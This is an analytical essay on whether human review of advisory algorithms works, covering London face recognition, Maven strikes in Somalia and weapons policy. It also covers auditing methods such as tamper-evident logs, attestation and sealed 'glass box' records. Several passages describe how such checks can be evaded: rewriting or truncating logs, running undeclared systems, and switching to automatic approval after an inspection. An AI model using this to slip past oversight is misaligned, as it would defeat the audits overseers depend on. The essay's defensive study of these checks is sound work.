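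The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers can look very alike. A human decision layer is meant to catch such mistakes, and the officers did notice that something was wrong. But they continued the stop, and Thompson had to show that he wasn't the wanted man.

The Metropolitan Police's threshold was 0.6 at the time. Between January and 10 September 2024, 2.1% of its alerts were false. The judgment confirms that the force had moved to 0.64 before the period in which it counted ten false alerts.

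Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court. The force replaced its policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson to settle the claim about the old one, so no court ruled on whether his stop was lawful. In April 2026, the judges dismissed the challenge to the new policy.

The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras. Under human rights law, rules that interfere with privacy must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. An expert for the claimants calculated that police could deploy cameras in 85% of London, or 62% on a revised estimate. The force replied that the usable parts of crime hotspots cover only 7.6% of the city. The judges held that the size of the area wasn't decisive, because officers can still exercise a broad power according to clear principles. The policy limits deployments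 to three purposes, sets criteria for each watchlist and requires an authorising officer to find each deployment proportionate.

The London court was asked whether officers had too much freedom, whereas in the SCHUFA case the worry was that the person at the end of the process contributed too little. A good system should avoid both problems by having rules limit who goes on the list and where the cameras stand, while giving the officer who looks at a match real freedom to reject it.

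The judgment contains little about that later step. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. Under the same policy, however, officers are generally expected to approach the person once they have assessed the alert. Nobody asked the court to decide how carefully officers assess alerts.

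Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants didn't argue that the use of the cameras was disproportionate. The judges found the racial discrimination argument too thin to accept and declined to speculate about permanent cameras such as those in Croydon. The ruling therefore upholds the policy against one kind of objection but isn't a general approval of live face recognition.

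One part of the reasoning is also open to doubt. The watchlist can include people wanted by the courts who have no connection with the area. Holgate and Farbey wrote that adding such names makes no difference to how far the system intrudes on innocent people's rights. Yet elsewhere they cite laboratory results, at a threshold of 0.6, in which the false positive rate rose from one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 names to one in 6,000 with 10,000 names. Each extra name gives an innocent passer-by another chance to match, though the effect may be small at the current threshold, since the force had 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

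### Human judgment over weapons

American policy on autonomy in weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person doesn't necessarily have to approve each shot.

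The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets and bring them to the operator's attention.

The argument that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems is based on these definitions. Maven, for example, isn't a weapon, but it can nominate a building to an analyst, whose commander then orders an aircraft to bomb it. The bomb may comply fully with the directive even if the nomination was wrong and nobody checked it.

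The directive's semi-autonomous category covers target-finding software built into a weapon, and the laws of war bind the commander whatever software the staff used. But neither creates a duty to test how well analysts review the nominations of a separate program. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do apply to such programs, but they are hardly more specific. For example, they require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care.

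Governments have been discussing a draft text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. The May 2025 draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and its measures include reducing automation bias among operators.

However, that draft concerns weapons that can select and engage a target without a person intervening. Automation bias can affect someone who decides to activate such a weapon, but it is a greater danger for someone approving a long queue of recommendations. The negotiators have recognised automation bias, but their draft leaves out many of the systems where it is most likely to occur.

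### Limits in a supplier's contract

A company can also restrict what its customers do with its software. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had adopted an AI strategy in January that called for contracts to permit any lawful use. Its officials said they didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations.

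On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

The attack on Iran began the day after Trump's order. Claude's reported work with Maven in that campaign wouldn't have broken Anthropic's rule on weapons, because people approved the targets. The company objected to removing people altogether from selecting and engaging targets, because it considered current models too unreliable, but an analyst who accepts every target the model suggests is still formally part of the process.

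OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The agreement's limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. This clause gives the company a way to enforce the government's rule but adds little where that rule has a gap.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a supplier that withdrew its software during an operation could endanger soldiers. Anthropic's best reply is that legislation moves slowly. American agencies can already buy large amounts of data about people's movements and contacts, and AI makes it much cheaper to combine that data into profiles. A contract can restrict this before Congress acts. But this protection is fragile because the public may never see the terms, people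 under surveillance usually can't enforce them, and the customer can switch to a supplier with fewer objections.

### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that people keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight therefore does harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt and lets the tool's buyers and developers blame the operator when it fails.

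One way to test the rules against this objection is to suppose that reviewers approve every output without looking.

| Rule | What follows if reviewers approve everything unread |
|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | The score probably counts as the decision, so the GDPR's ban applies unless there is an exception |
| Passenger-records judgment | The authority has breached its duty to review each match |
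| AI Act, Article 14 | The supplier may still have complied, if the design allowed proper oversight |
| AI Act, two-person rule | The organisation has breached it, unless the exception for police and borders applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | The decision counts as solely automated, which is lawful in some cases |
| Directive 3000.09 | A separate target-nomination program is probably outside the rule |
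| Anthropic's limit on weapons | No breach, as long as a person approves each target |

Several of the rules do better than Green's objection might suggest, because they attach a legal consequence to approving a recommendation without reading it. They are much weaker when a reviewer looks briefly, sincerely tries to find mistakes and misses most of them. That reviewer has applied the criteria and may have been meaningfully involved, but the tool's errors still get through. Green's argument is strongest in this case, and the face-matching experiments support it.

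Poor oversight can still be better than none. If a legislature repealed the review requirement but kept the tool, false matches that officials now discard would go straight to the police. The passenger-screening officials show that people can remove many errors when they have information the software lacks. A court can also enforce a legal duty to review, and without one, a person wrongly flagged might have no rule to cite.

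This reply defends review of a tool already in use, but doesn't justify buying the tool. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before a public body approves the purchase. A police force could test its oversight of face recognition by giving officers matches with known answers. Green's standard would be much harder to meet for software that identifies members of an armed group, because the true answers are often unknown. Applied strictly, it would keep many such systems out of use. An army could object that its analysts also make mistakes without software, but it would then need evidence that they make fewer with it.

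## What outcome figures can show about restraint

Once an advisory system is in use, the evidence agencies cite most often is outcome figures, such as the number of recommendations reviewers reject, wrongful arrests, and civilian deaths. These figures depend on the software, the reviewers and the surrounding conditions, so the reviewers' effect is hard to isolate.

### The override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct one. Then

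$$\text{override rate} = qs + (1-q)f$$

One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different reviewers can have the same rejection rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations. One rejects every wrong recommendation and no correct ones, while the other rejects only 10% of the wrong recommendations and about 2.9% of the correct ones.

| | Perfect reviewer | Poor reviewer |
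|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 50 | 30 |
| Correct ones rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones approved | 0 | 270 |

The share of approved recommendations that are wrong would distinguish the two reviewers. It is zero for the perfect reviewer and 28% for the poor one, so an auditor who investigated ten of the poor reviewer's approvals at random would find at least one error about 96% of the time. The software's error rate would be less useful. Even if an agency proved that 5% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer could reach a 5% override rate by rejecting every twentieth one unread.

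Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose 10% of the software's advice is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors and rejects 1% of the correct advice. The override rate is then 8.9%. If it later falls to 4.2%, the software may have improved until only 4% of its advice was wrong, or the software may be no better and the reviewer may now catch only a third of the errors.

### Strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

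In December 2017, an early version of Maven that identified people and vehicles in drone footage reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars and the news site The Intercept compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts in the first three rows below, and the last row divides deaths by strikes.

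| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Recorded harm rose on every measure, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 come from the higher toll per strike, but the evidence that strikes became riskier is weak. The share of strikes that caused recorded harm rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

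The rules for strikes had also changed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in those four countries, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

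The timing of the increase suggests that the rules contributed more to it than the software did. Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports Amnesty International's figures of 34 strikes in 2017 after Trump's designation, which the article dates to April, and 47 in 2018. That is about four a month both before and after Maven arrived. But the pace rose to 12 a month in early 2019, which could reflect later adoption of the software or a decision to attack more often.

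A fairer test would compare strikes from April to December 2017 with those that followed, since the looser rules covered both periods. Strikes were already killing civilians in the earlier period. According to Amnesty's account, described in The Intercept (2019), three men who had been irrigating fields lay down under a tree for the night on 12 November 2017, and a strike killed them about an hour later. Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for the deaths, which occurred before Maven arrived.

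Changes in reporting complicate the comparison further. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars (2020) then spent nine months reviewing the records back to 2007 and found significantly more local reports of civilian harm than were previously known. Reviewing both periods together makes the comparison fairer, but witnesses and online posts were probably easier to find for a strike in 2019 than for one in 2016.

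It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it sometimes spotted people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some strikes in the "after" period may therefore have occurred while the software was disconnected.

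Even the military may not keep track of when it uses AI in targeting. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Maven with helping to identify them. The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* (2026) reports that the command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI.

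Recorded civilian harm in Somalia did not fall after Maven arrived, so the burden of proof is on people who say the software protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali record does not support that claim. If Maven made each strike safer but also helped the military carry out more of them, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep the total at 25.

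The figures can't show that Maven caused the increase, or that fewer people would have died without it. Counting deaths also can't test supporters' claims about what might have happened. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team said that the ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted the team's AI sooner.

The death toll is also weak evidence about the reviewers, because it could have been the same whether they rejected thousands of bad detections or none.

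### No arrests after a false alert

Favourable figures need the same scrutiny. The Metropolitan Police says that live face recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and that nobody was arrested because of a false alert. By the force's account, officers recognised all ten false alerts before any led to an arrest, which is evidence that the whole process works.

Ten cases are too few to show that such arrests are very rare. Even if one false alert in ten led to an arrest, ten false alerts would lead to no arrests 35% of the time.

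The count also comes from the force whose work it measures. If officers mistook a man for someone on the watchlist and arrested him, they would at first record the alert as correct. It would be counted as a false alert only if someone at the police station discovered the mistake and corrected the log. The force doesn't explain in its statement who looks for such cases. An independent auditor could search custody records for people released because officers had arrested the wrong person.

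Counting only arrests also leaves out less serious harms. Shaun Thompson's stop took place seven months before the period began, but it ended without an arrest, so the force could have made the same claim even if the stop had happened during the period.

False alerts also don't include unnecessary stops of people whom the software identified correctly. In the BBC report, Big Brother Watch objects that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The numbers are consistent with this, since 962 arrests are fewer than half of the 2,077 alerts. Some of the others were under court-imposed conditions, and officers stop such people to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. The police can argue that such checks deter offences, but the false alert rate can't show whether the other 27 stops were worthwhile.

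### When outcomes carry weight

Outcomes are much better evidence of a system's effect when sites receive it in random order. An army could give software to a randomly chosen half of its sites in January and to the rest in July. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians then falls from 12% to 8% at the first group and from 12% to 11% at the sites still waiting. A change in the rules or in reporting would affect both groups, so it could explain the one-point fall they share, but the other three points would probably be due to the software.

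Maven's spread offered a chance to do this. Kraus reports that it reached more than 60 sites in 2018. But commanders may have sent it first to the busiest sites or the most willing units, which would make a comparison less reliable. Reliably distinguishing a 12% harm rate from a 9% one would also take about 1,600 strikes in each group, roughly ten times as many as Airwars recorded in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived.

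Such a trial would measure the combined effect of the software and its reviewers. To measure what review adds, an agency would have to vary the review itself, for instance by assigning a second reviewer to a random half of the cases.

Outcome figures are also stronger evidence when someone independent records them. On 1 April 2018, an American strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but admitted a year later that two of the dead were a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). In 2020, the command still said that those were the only two civilian casualties of hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade. But The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded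 at least 18 civilians.

Independent recorders also cannot always establish who caused a death. Africa Command confirms that it carried out strikes around the southern town of Jamaame in November 2025, but says there isn't enough evidence to link them to reported civilian deaths there. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* adds that a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 civilian deaths during fighting and airstrikes in the area but could not determine which forces caused each one. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that the command no longer gives complete details after strikes, and in some cases gives no location or casualty assessment.

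An imperfect count can still discredit a claim if the gap between them is large enough. On a generous reading, the command's position in 2020 meant that one strike in 200 harmed a civilian. At that rate, fewer than one harmful strike would be expected among 153, but Airwars recorded about 31. Even if two-thirds of those reports were wrong, ten would remain, and the chance of ten or more at that rate is less than one in a million.

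Outcome figures can disprove only specific claims. Civilian harm does not necessarily mean that a recommendation was wrong, because a commander may correctly identify a fighter and knowingly accept a risk to the family next door. A high civilian death toll can therefore disprove a promise that strikes rarely hurt civilians, but it does not by itself show that analysts misidentified the targets.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a clean record

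One bad outcome can expose a failed safeguard. The Minab school strike, for example, exposed outdated target records. The Intercept published a Pentagon inquiry into the El Buur strike, which acknowledged that a woman and child had died but found that the personnel involved had followed standard procedures. If that finding is right, the procedures were not enough to protect them.

A good outcome is usually weaker evidence. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of wrong recommendations and a careless one catches 10%, and each recommendation has a 2% chance of being wrong. The table gives the chance that each reviewer lets no errors through.

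| Recommendations reviewed | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 70% |
| 200 | 67% | 3% |

Suppose an outsider initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If no errors get through in 20 recommendations, the probability that the reviewer is careful rises only from 50% to 58%. If at least one error gets through, the probability that the reviewer is careless rises from 50% to 89%. A missed error is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean record, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since even a careful reviewer sometimes misses one.

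A long clean record is strong evidence of careful review only if mistakes come to light and wrong recommendations are not too rare. If every mistake comes to light, a careless reviewer has only a 3% chance of getting through 200 recommendations without one. If only one mistake in ten does, the chance of an apparently clean record rises to 70%. The chance is also about 70% when conditions are easy and only one recommendation in 500 is wrong, even if every mistake comes to light.

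A system can also have a clean record because operators rarely use it. If no civilians had died during the months when operators in Somalia had Maven disconnected, that would not have been evidence that anyone was reviewing its detections well.

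## Checking that human approval is required and recorded

A system's design, unlike its outcome figures, can show whether a person had to approve a recommendation before it took effect, but only if the agency states its claim precisely. The claim "a human decides" doesn't specify which actions it covers, what counts as a decision or which records would prove it.

### Four claims an outsider can check

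*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains how to make such a statement testable by an auditor. The paper is about software that does tasks for a company, such as sending emails, but the method also suits policing and targeting. The claim has to specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A single proven violation then contradicts the claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every action and that every action complied. If an essential record is missing, the auditor may be unable to reach a verdict either way.

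In Zhao's fictional example, a firm says a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a separate server to issue an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. In March, the software emails a document to a press address. The software's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so the claim is false for March. The firm lost the server's log for the hour of another email when it moved its data, so nobody can tell whether that email complied.

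The click may have been genuine, but the only record of it came from the software the auditor was checking. A targeting program that writes "approved by Captain Smith" in its own log has the same weakness.

For an advisory system, "a human decides" can be broken down into four claims:

| Claim | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No action goes ahead without an identified person's approval | Control approvals from a separate server, and prove that the software can't skip them | Orders by phone, borrowed passwords |
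| The approver had the evidence open | Log what the screen displayed and for how long | Whether the approver read it |
| The model and threshold are the declared ones | Compare the running system with a sealed declaration | A second, undeclared system |
| Every use is on record | Compare the log with a record that someone else keeps | Uses that neither record captures |

All four claims can be true of an officer who approves everything without thinking, which only tests of the reviewers themselves can reveal.

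### Access controls and separation of duties

An access control checks who someone is and what they are allowed to do. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, the computer that runs the agent holds neither the rules nor the keys for authorising the agent's actions. A targeting system could work the same way. The software proposes a building as a target, and an officer logs in to a separate approval server with a physical key. The server shows the exact coordinates and, if the officer approves, signs a message containing the officer's identity, the coordinates and an expiry time. The system that sends orders to aircraft checks the signature and refuses any order with different coordinates.

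The approval has to include these details. If it read only "strike approved", a software fault could apply it to the building next door. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires logs to include the action requested but does not require details such as an email's recipient. Under an equivalent military rule, a log could list strikes without their coordinates.

Separation of duties means nobody can complete a sensitive process alone. The analyst who nominates a target can't approve it, and the engineer who adjusts a threshold can't authorise the adjustment. This protects against one careless or dishonest person, but two people can collude, and a junior officer may sign whatever a commander wants.

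One approval can also cover many items. The policy in Zhao's example lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. An army could say that a person approves every target when an officer has signed a single list of 300 targets. The claim should therefore state how many items one approval may cover.

### Proving that approval comes first

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible sequence of events in a model of a program, while ordinary testing covers only some of the ways people might use the program.

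Suppose each target is always in one of five states: Proposed, Open, Approved, Issued or Closed. A target moves from Proposed to Open when an officer looks at the evidence. From there, a valid signature moves it to Approved, and a rejection moves it to Closed. A proposal that nobody opens in time also moves to Closed. An approved target moves to Issued when the order goes out. In a diagram of these states, the only arrow into Issued starts at Approved, and the only arrow into Approved starts at Open and requires a valid signature. Every route to an order therefore passes through an approval, which proves the rule for this diagram.

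Real software has more transitions between states. Suppose a programmer lets analysts correct the coordinates of an approved target without changing its state. An approval still comes before every order, but the order may be for a place that nobody approved. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, could find this sequence (open, approve, edit, issue), but only if someone had told it to check that the ordered coordinates match the approved ones. If it checked only that an approval comes before every order, it would report no fault. The programmer could fix the fault by sending edited targets back to the Proposed state.

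The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of targets. Ten targets with five states each have 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million, which a computer can search. A hundred targets have about 8 × 10⁶⁹, too many to search. Engineers can instead prove the rule for one target and then show that the targets don't affect one another.

The proof covers the model, and the finished program may differ from it. Engineers can narrow this gap by verifying the program's code as well, but the proof still doesn't cover how people in the organisation behave. A commander can read coordinates over the radio, an officer can lend someone a key, or an administrator can type "Approved" straight into the database. An inspector therefore also has to find out how people pass on orders in practice and who has administrator access.

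### How a tamper-evident log works

A record of approvals is useful evidence only if nobody can secretly change it. A tamper-evident log relies on a cryptographic digest, or hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest.

Each log entry includes the digest of the previous entry. In aiAuthZ, the computer combines that digest with the entry's number and contents to calculate a new one:

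$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *hᵢ* is its digest, *H* is the digest function, and the vertical bars join the pieces.

Suppose entry 41 says that an officer rejected a target, and someone later changes it to "approved". The entry no longer matches its digest. They could calculate a new digest, but entry 42 contains the old one, so they would have to change entry 42 as well, then 43, and so on to the end. A checking program that repeats the calculations can find the first mismatch. *AuditWeave* (2026) points out that this check requires only a single file and the program.

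The chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who can rewrite the whole file. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic material, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. An administrator could also delete entries from the end, because the first 900 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain are themselves a valid chain.

The agency can fix this by regularly sending the latest digest and the number of entries to an outside party, such as a court or regulator. If it sends them on Friday, when the log has 1,000 entries, nobody can later alter or remove any of those entries without causing a mismatch. The agency can still rewrite anything it added after the last digest, so sending digests hourly instead of weekly reduces the time for undetected changes from a week to an hour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log under the operator's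 control still requires trust in the operator.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it. An agency could also keep two versions of the log and send digests of one to the regulator and digests of the other to a court, so the recipients need to compare the digests they receive.

Keeping and checking such a log takes little computing time or data. With a simple chain, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million could require 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced this to 3 kilobytes by arranging the digests in a tree, where each digest combines the two below it. A tree for 80 million entries has about 27 levels, and the proof needs roughly one digest from each. Their prototype processed 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, it could log a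 year of retrospective face searches by British police, roughly 300,000, in about three minutes.

### What each entry must contain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes entries with an event number, a time, the model's identity and a free-form field for details. An advisory system needs more than this to support the four claims:

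| Part of the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Item number, time, score and recommendation | Whether every item shown has an entry |
| Versions of the model and watchlist, and the threshold | Whether the settings were the declared ones |
| Images and documents displayed, with times | Whether the evidence was open before the approval |
| Each reviewer's identity, answer and later changes | Who approved or rejected the item |
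| The exact person or coordinates approved, and the expiry time | Whether the action matched the approval |
| Final status: approved, rejected, withdrawn or expired unopened | What happened to items that led to no action |
| Changes to settings and user permissions | Who could have weakened the rules |
| The previous entry's digest | Whether someone altered the log |

The software should log each recommendation when it appears, before anyone responds to it. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations in a day, and officers open 400, approve 380 and reject 20. A log of decisions alone would have 400 entries, while the full log would also include the 600 recommendations that nobody opened. If the full log showed 500 approvals but still only 400 recommendations opened, officers would have approved at least 100 people or buildings without anyone opening the evidence.

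A detailed log can become a surveillance record of innocent people. To limit this, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their digests, so the chain remains valid. An auditor can then confirm that an officer approved a match, but can't look at the faces again. Keeping the images from a small random sample of entries for longer would let auditors recheck some matches.

### Events that never reach the log

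A digest can show that a log entry was changed, but not that an event was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals because its recorder can protect only the events it receives. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions against signed mandates, and claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. This may be true of actions that go through the system, but an order given by telephone wouldn't appear in its log.

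Zhao proposes comparing the approval log with a record that someone else keeps and that must include every relevant action. If an air base's munitions store issued 100 bombs that aircraft dropped, and the approval log covers only 97, someone needs to explain the other three. Approvals should also be checked against the bombs issued, because an approval without a matching bomb could mean a cancelled strike or a missing delivery record. A second record proved useful in Britain, where Home Office figures revealed thousands of searches by police forces that had denied making any.

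Comparing records works better for actions than for advice. An analyst could see a building on the software's ranked list and then nominate it by hand. The munitions record and the approval would match, but neither would show that software had suggested the building. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare nominations with a log of who had viewed the software's lists. Even that comparison could miss an analyst who heard about the building from a colleague who had seen the list.

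### Showing which model and threshold ran

An agency can declare its settings without making them public. It combines the model file, the threshold and a long random number, and publishes a digest of the combination, called a commitment. An inspector who later receives the originals can recalculate the digest and confirm that the agency hasn't changed its declaration. Without the random number, a supplier that already had the model could find the threshold by trying all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 until one gave the published digest.

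A commitment doesn't show that the agency ran the model it declared, but hardware attestation can provide some evidence that it did. A chip calculates a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates confirming that a specific model produced an output from specific inputs, and notes that an open-source version with limited functions already exists. An inspector should send a new random number for the chip to include in each certificate, so the agency can't reuse an old certificate.

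Attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody having extracted the key. It also cannot detect an undeclared computer in the next room. Chips that run only authorised software could help with this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that making them tamper-proof still involves major technical challenges.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a committed model and threshold produced a result, without revealing the model or threshold or requiring trust in the chip. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. If one proof for a large language model takes 800 seconds on one chip, proving one run for each of 5,000 targets a day would require 47 chips running continuously, while proving a random 1% would take one chip about 11 hours a day. Proofs for face recognition should take less computation because the models are usually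 much smaller. Attestation requires far less computation than these proofs because the chip signs a short statement instead of proving every step.

None of these methods shows that the model is good or its input is correct. If the declared model labels a clinic as a barracks because of an outdated record, a valid proof will confirm that the model produced this label.

### Inspection under secrecy

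An inspector needs to see enough to verify a claim, while the agency wants to protect its sources, targets and software. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it 30 days in advance, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host country could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored the equipment in its own facility between uses.

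These rules protected the host's secrets but gave it opportunities to tamper with the equipment. Inspectors mainly checked that the neutron detectors responded to a known source, and did little or no testing of the software for tampering. Someone inspecting a targeting system could face the same problem with a program that reads secret logs and reports only "pass" or "fail". The host would want to examine the program for leaks, and the inspector would need to confirm that the host hadn't changed it.

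Nuclear inspectors also have something physical to measure. Under an earlier treaty, they used neutron readings to tell missile types apart, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computations. Studying a neural network's internal workings can't yet substitute for physical measurements, because the methods don't give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

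*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of audit would combine short-notice visits, hardware attestation and continuous monitoring for deception. Earlier researchers cited in the paper think this isn't yet feasible.

### Sealed records of human control over weapons

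*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to verify human control without showing a weapon's software to foreign inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants limits on military robots. Their plan assumes a treaty that bans weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, with a few exceptions for defence against incoming missiles.

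Under the plan, the control console records the video and data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and each command. The operator and the commander, who may be the same person, are personally responsible for physical keys needed to use the weapon. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console calculates a digest of the record up to that moment and stores the digest with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.

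The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect only the digests and times, which reveal nothing about the records' content. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the digest from the console. If the weapon fired before the operator's command, the command can't have caused the attack. If the organisation has good reason to suspect a violation, it can ask for the full record and check it against the digest.

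Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggested that inspectors might also open some records at random. This would help detect violations that raise no suspicion. If 50 of 1,000 attacks had no human approval, a random check of 60 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

The records can't fully prove that a person was in control. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and a state could have someone press a button whenever software recommended an attack. The plan also seals records only for the period immediately before an attack. A building may have been on a target list for months, so for an advisory system, the sealed record would have to start when the software nominated the building as a target. Such a record of the Minab school strike could have shown whether AI nominated the school or summarised its file.

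Gubrud and Altmann set an even stricter standard for the commander, who must hold fire unless able to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or target recognition. An army that used Maven to identify targets could meet this standard only if its commanders also had enough raw evidence to judge for themselves.

### If the software changes after inspection

Critics of such treaties object that a state could pass an inspection and change its software the next day. For example, an advisory system might require a signature during the inspection and later approve targets automatically after 30 seconds. Gubrud and Altmann say that making a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and that it is virtually impossible to prove no such option exists, so they would verify human control over each attack instead. Their method could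 expose automatic approval, but only after an attack had taken place.

Within one country, an agency can make secret software changes harder by requiring two people to approve each update, logging it, and attesting the software every time it starts. Between states, the inspected side can stop cooperating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses adapting chips to verify commitments about military equipment, such as drones, but a state could halt the verification at any moment or replace the chip in wartime. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides want verification and either can respond when the other stops. That is more plausible in peacetime than during a war, when a state may gain more from faster attacks than it loses by ending inspections.

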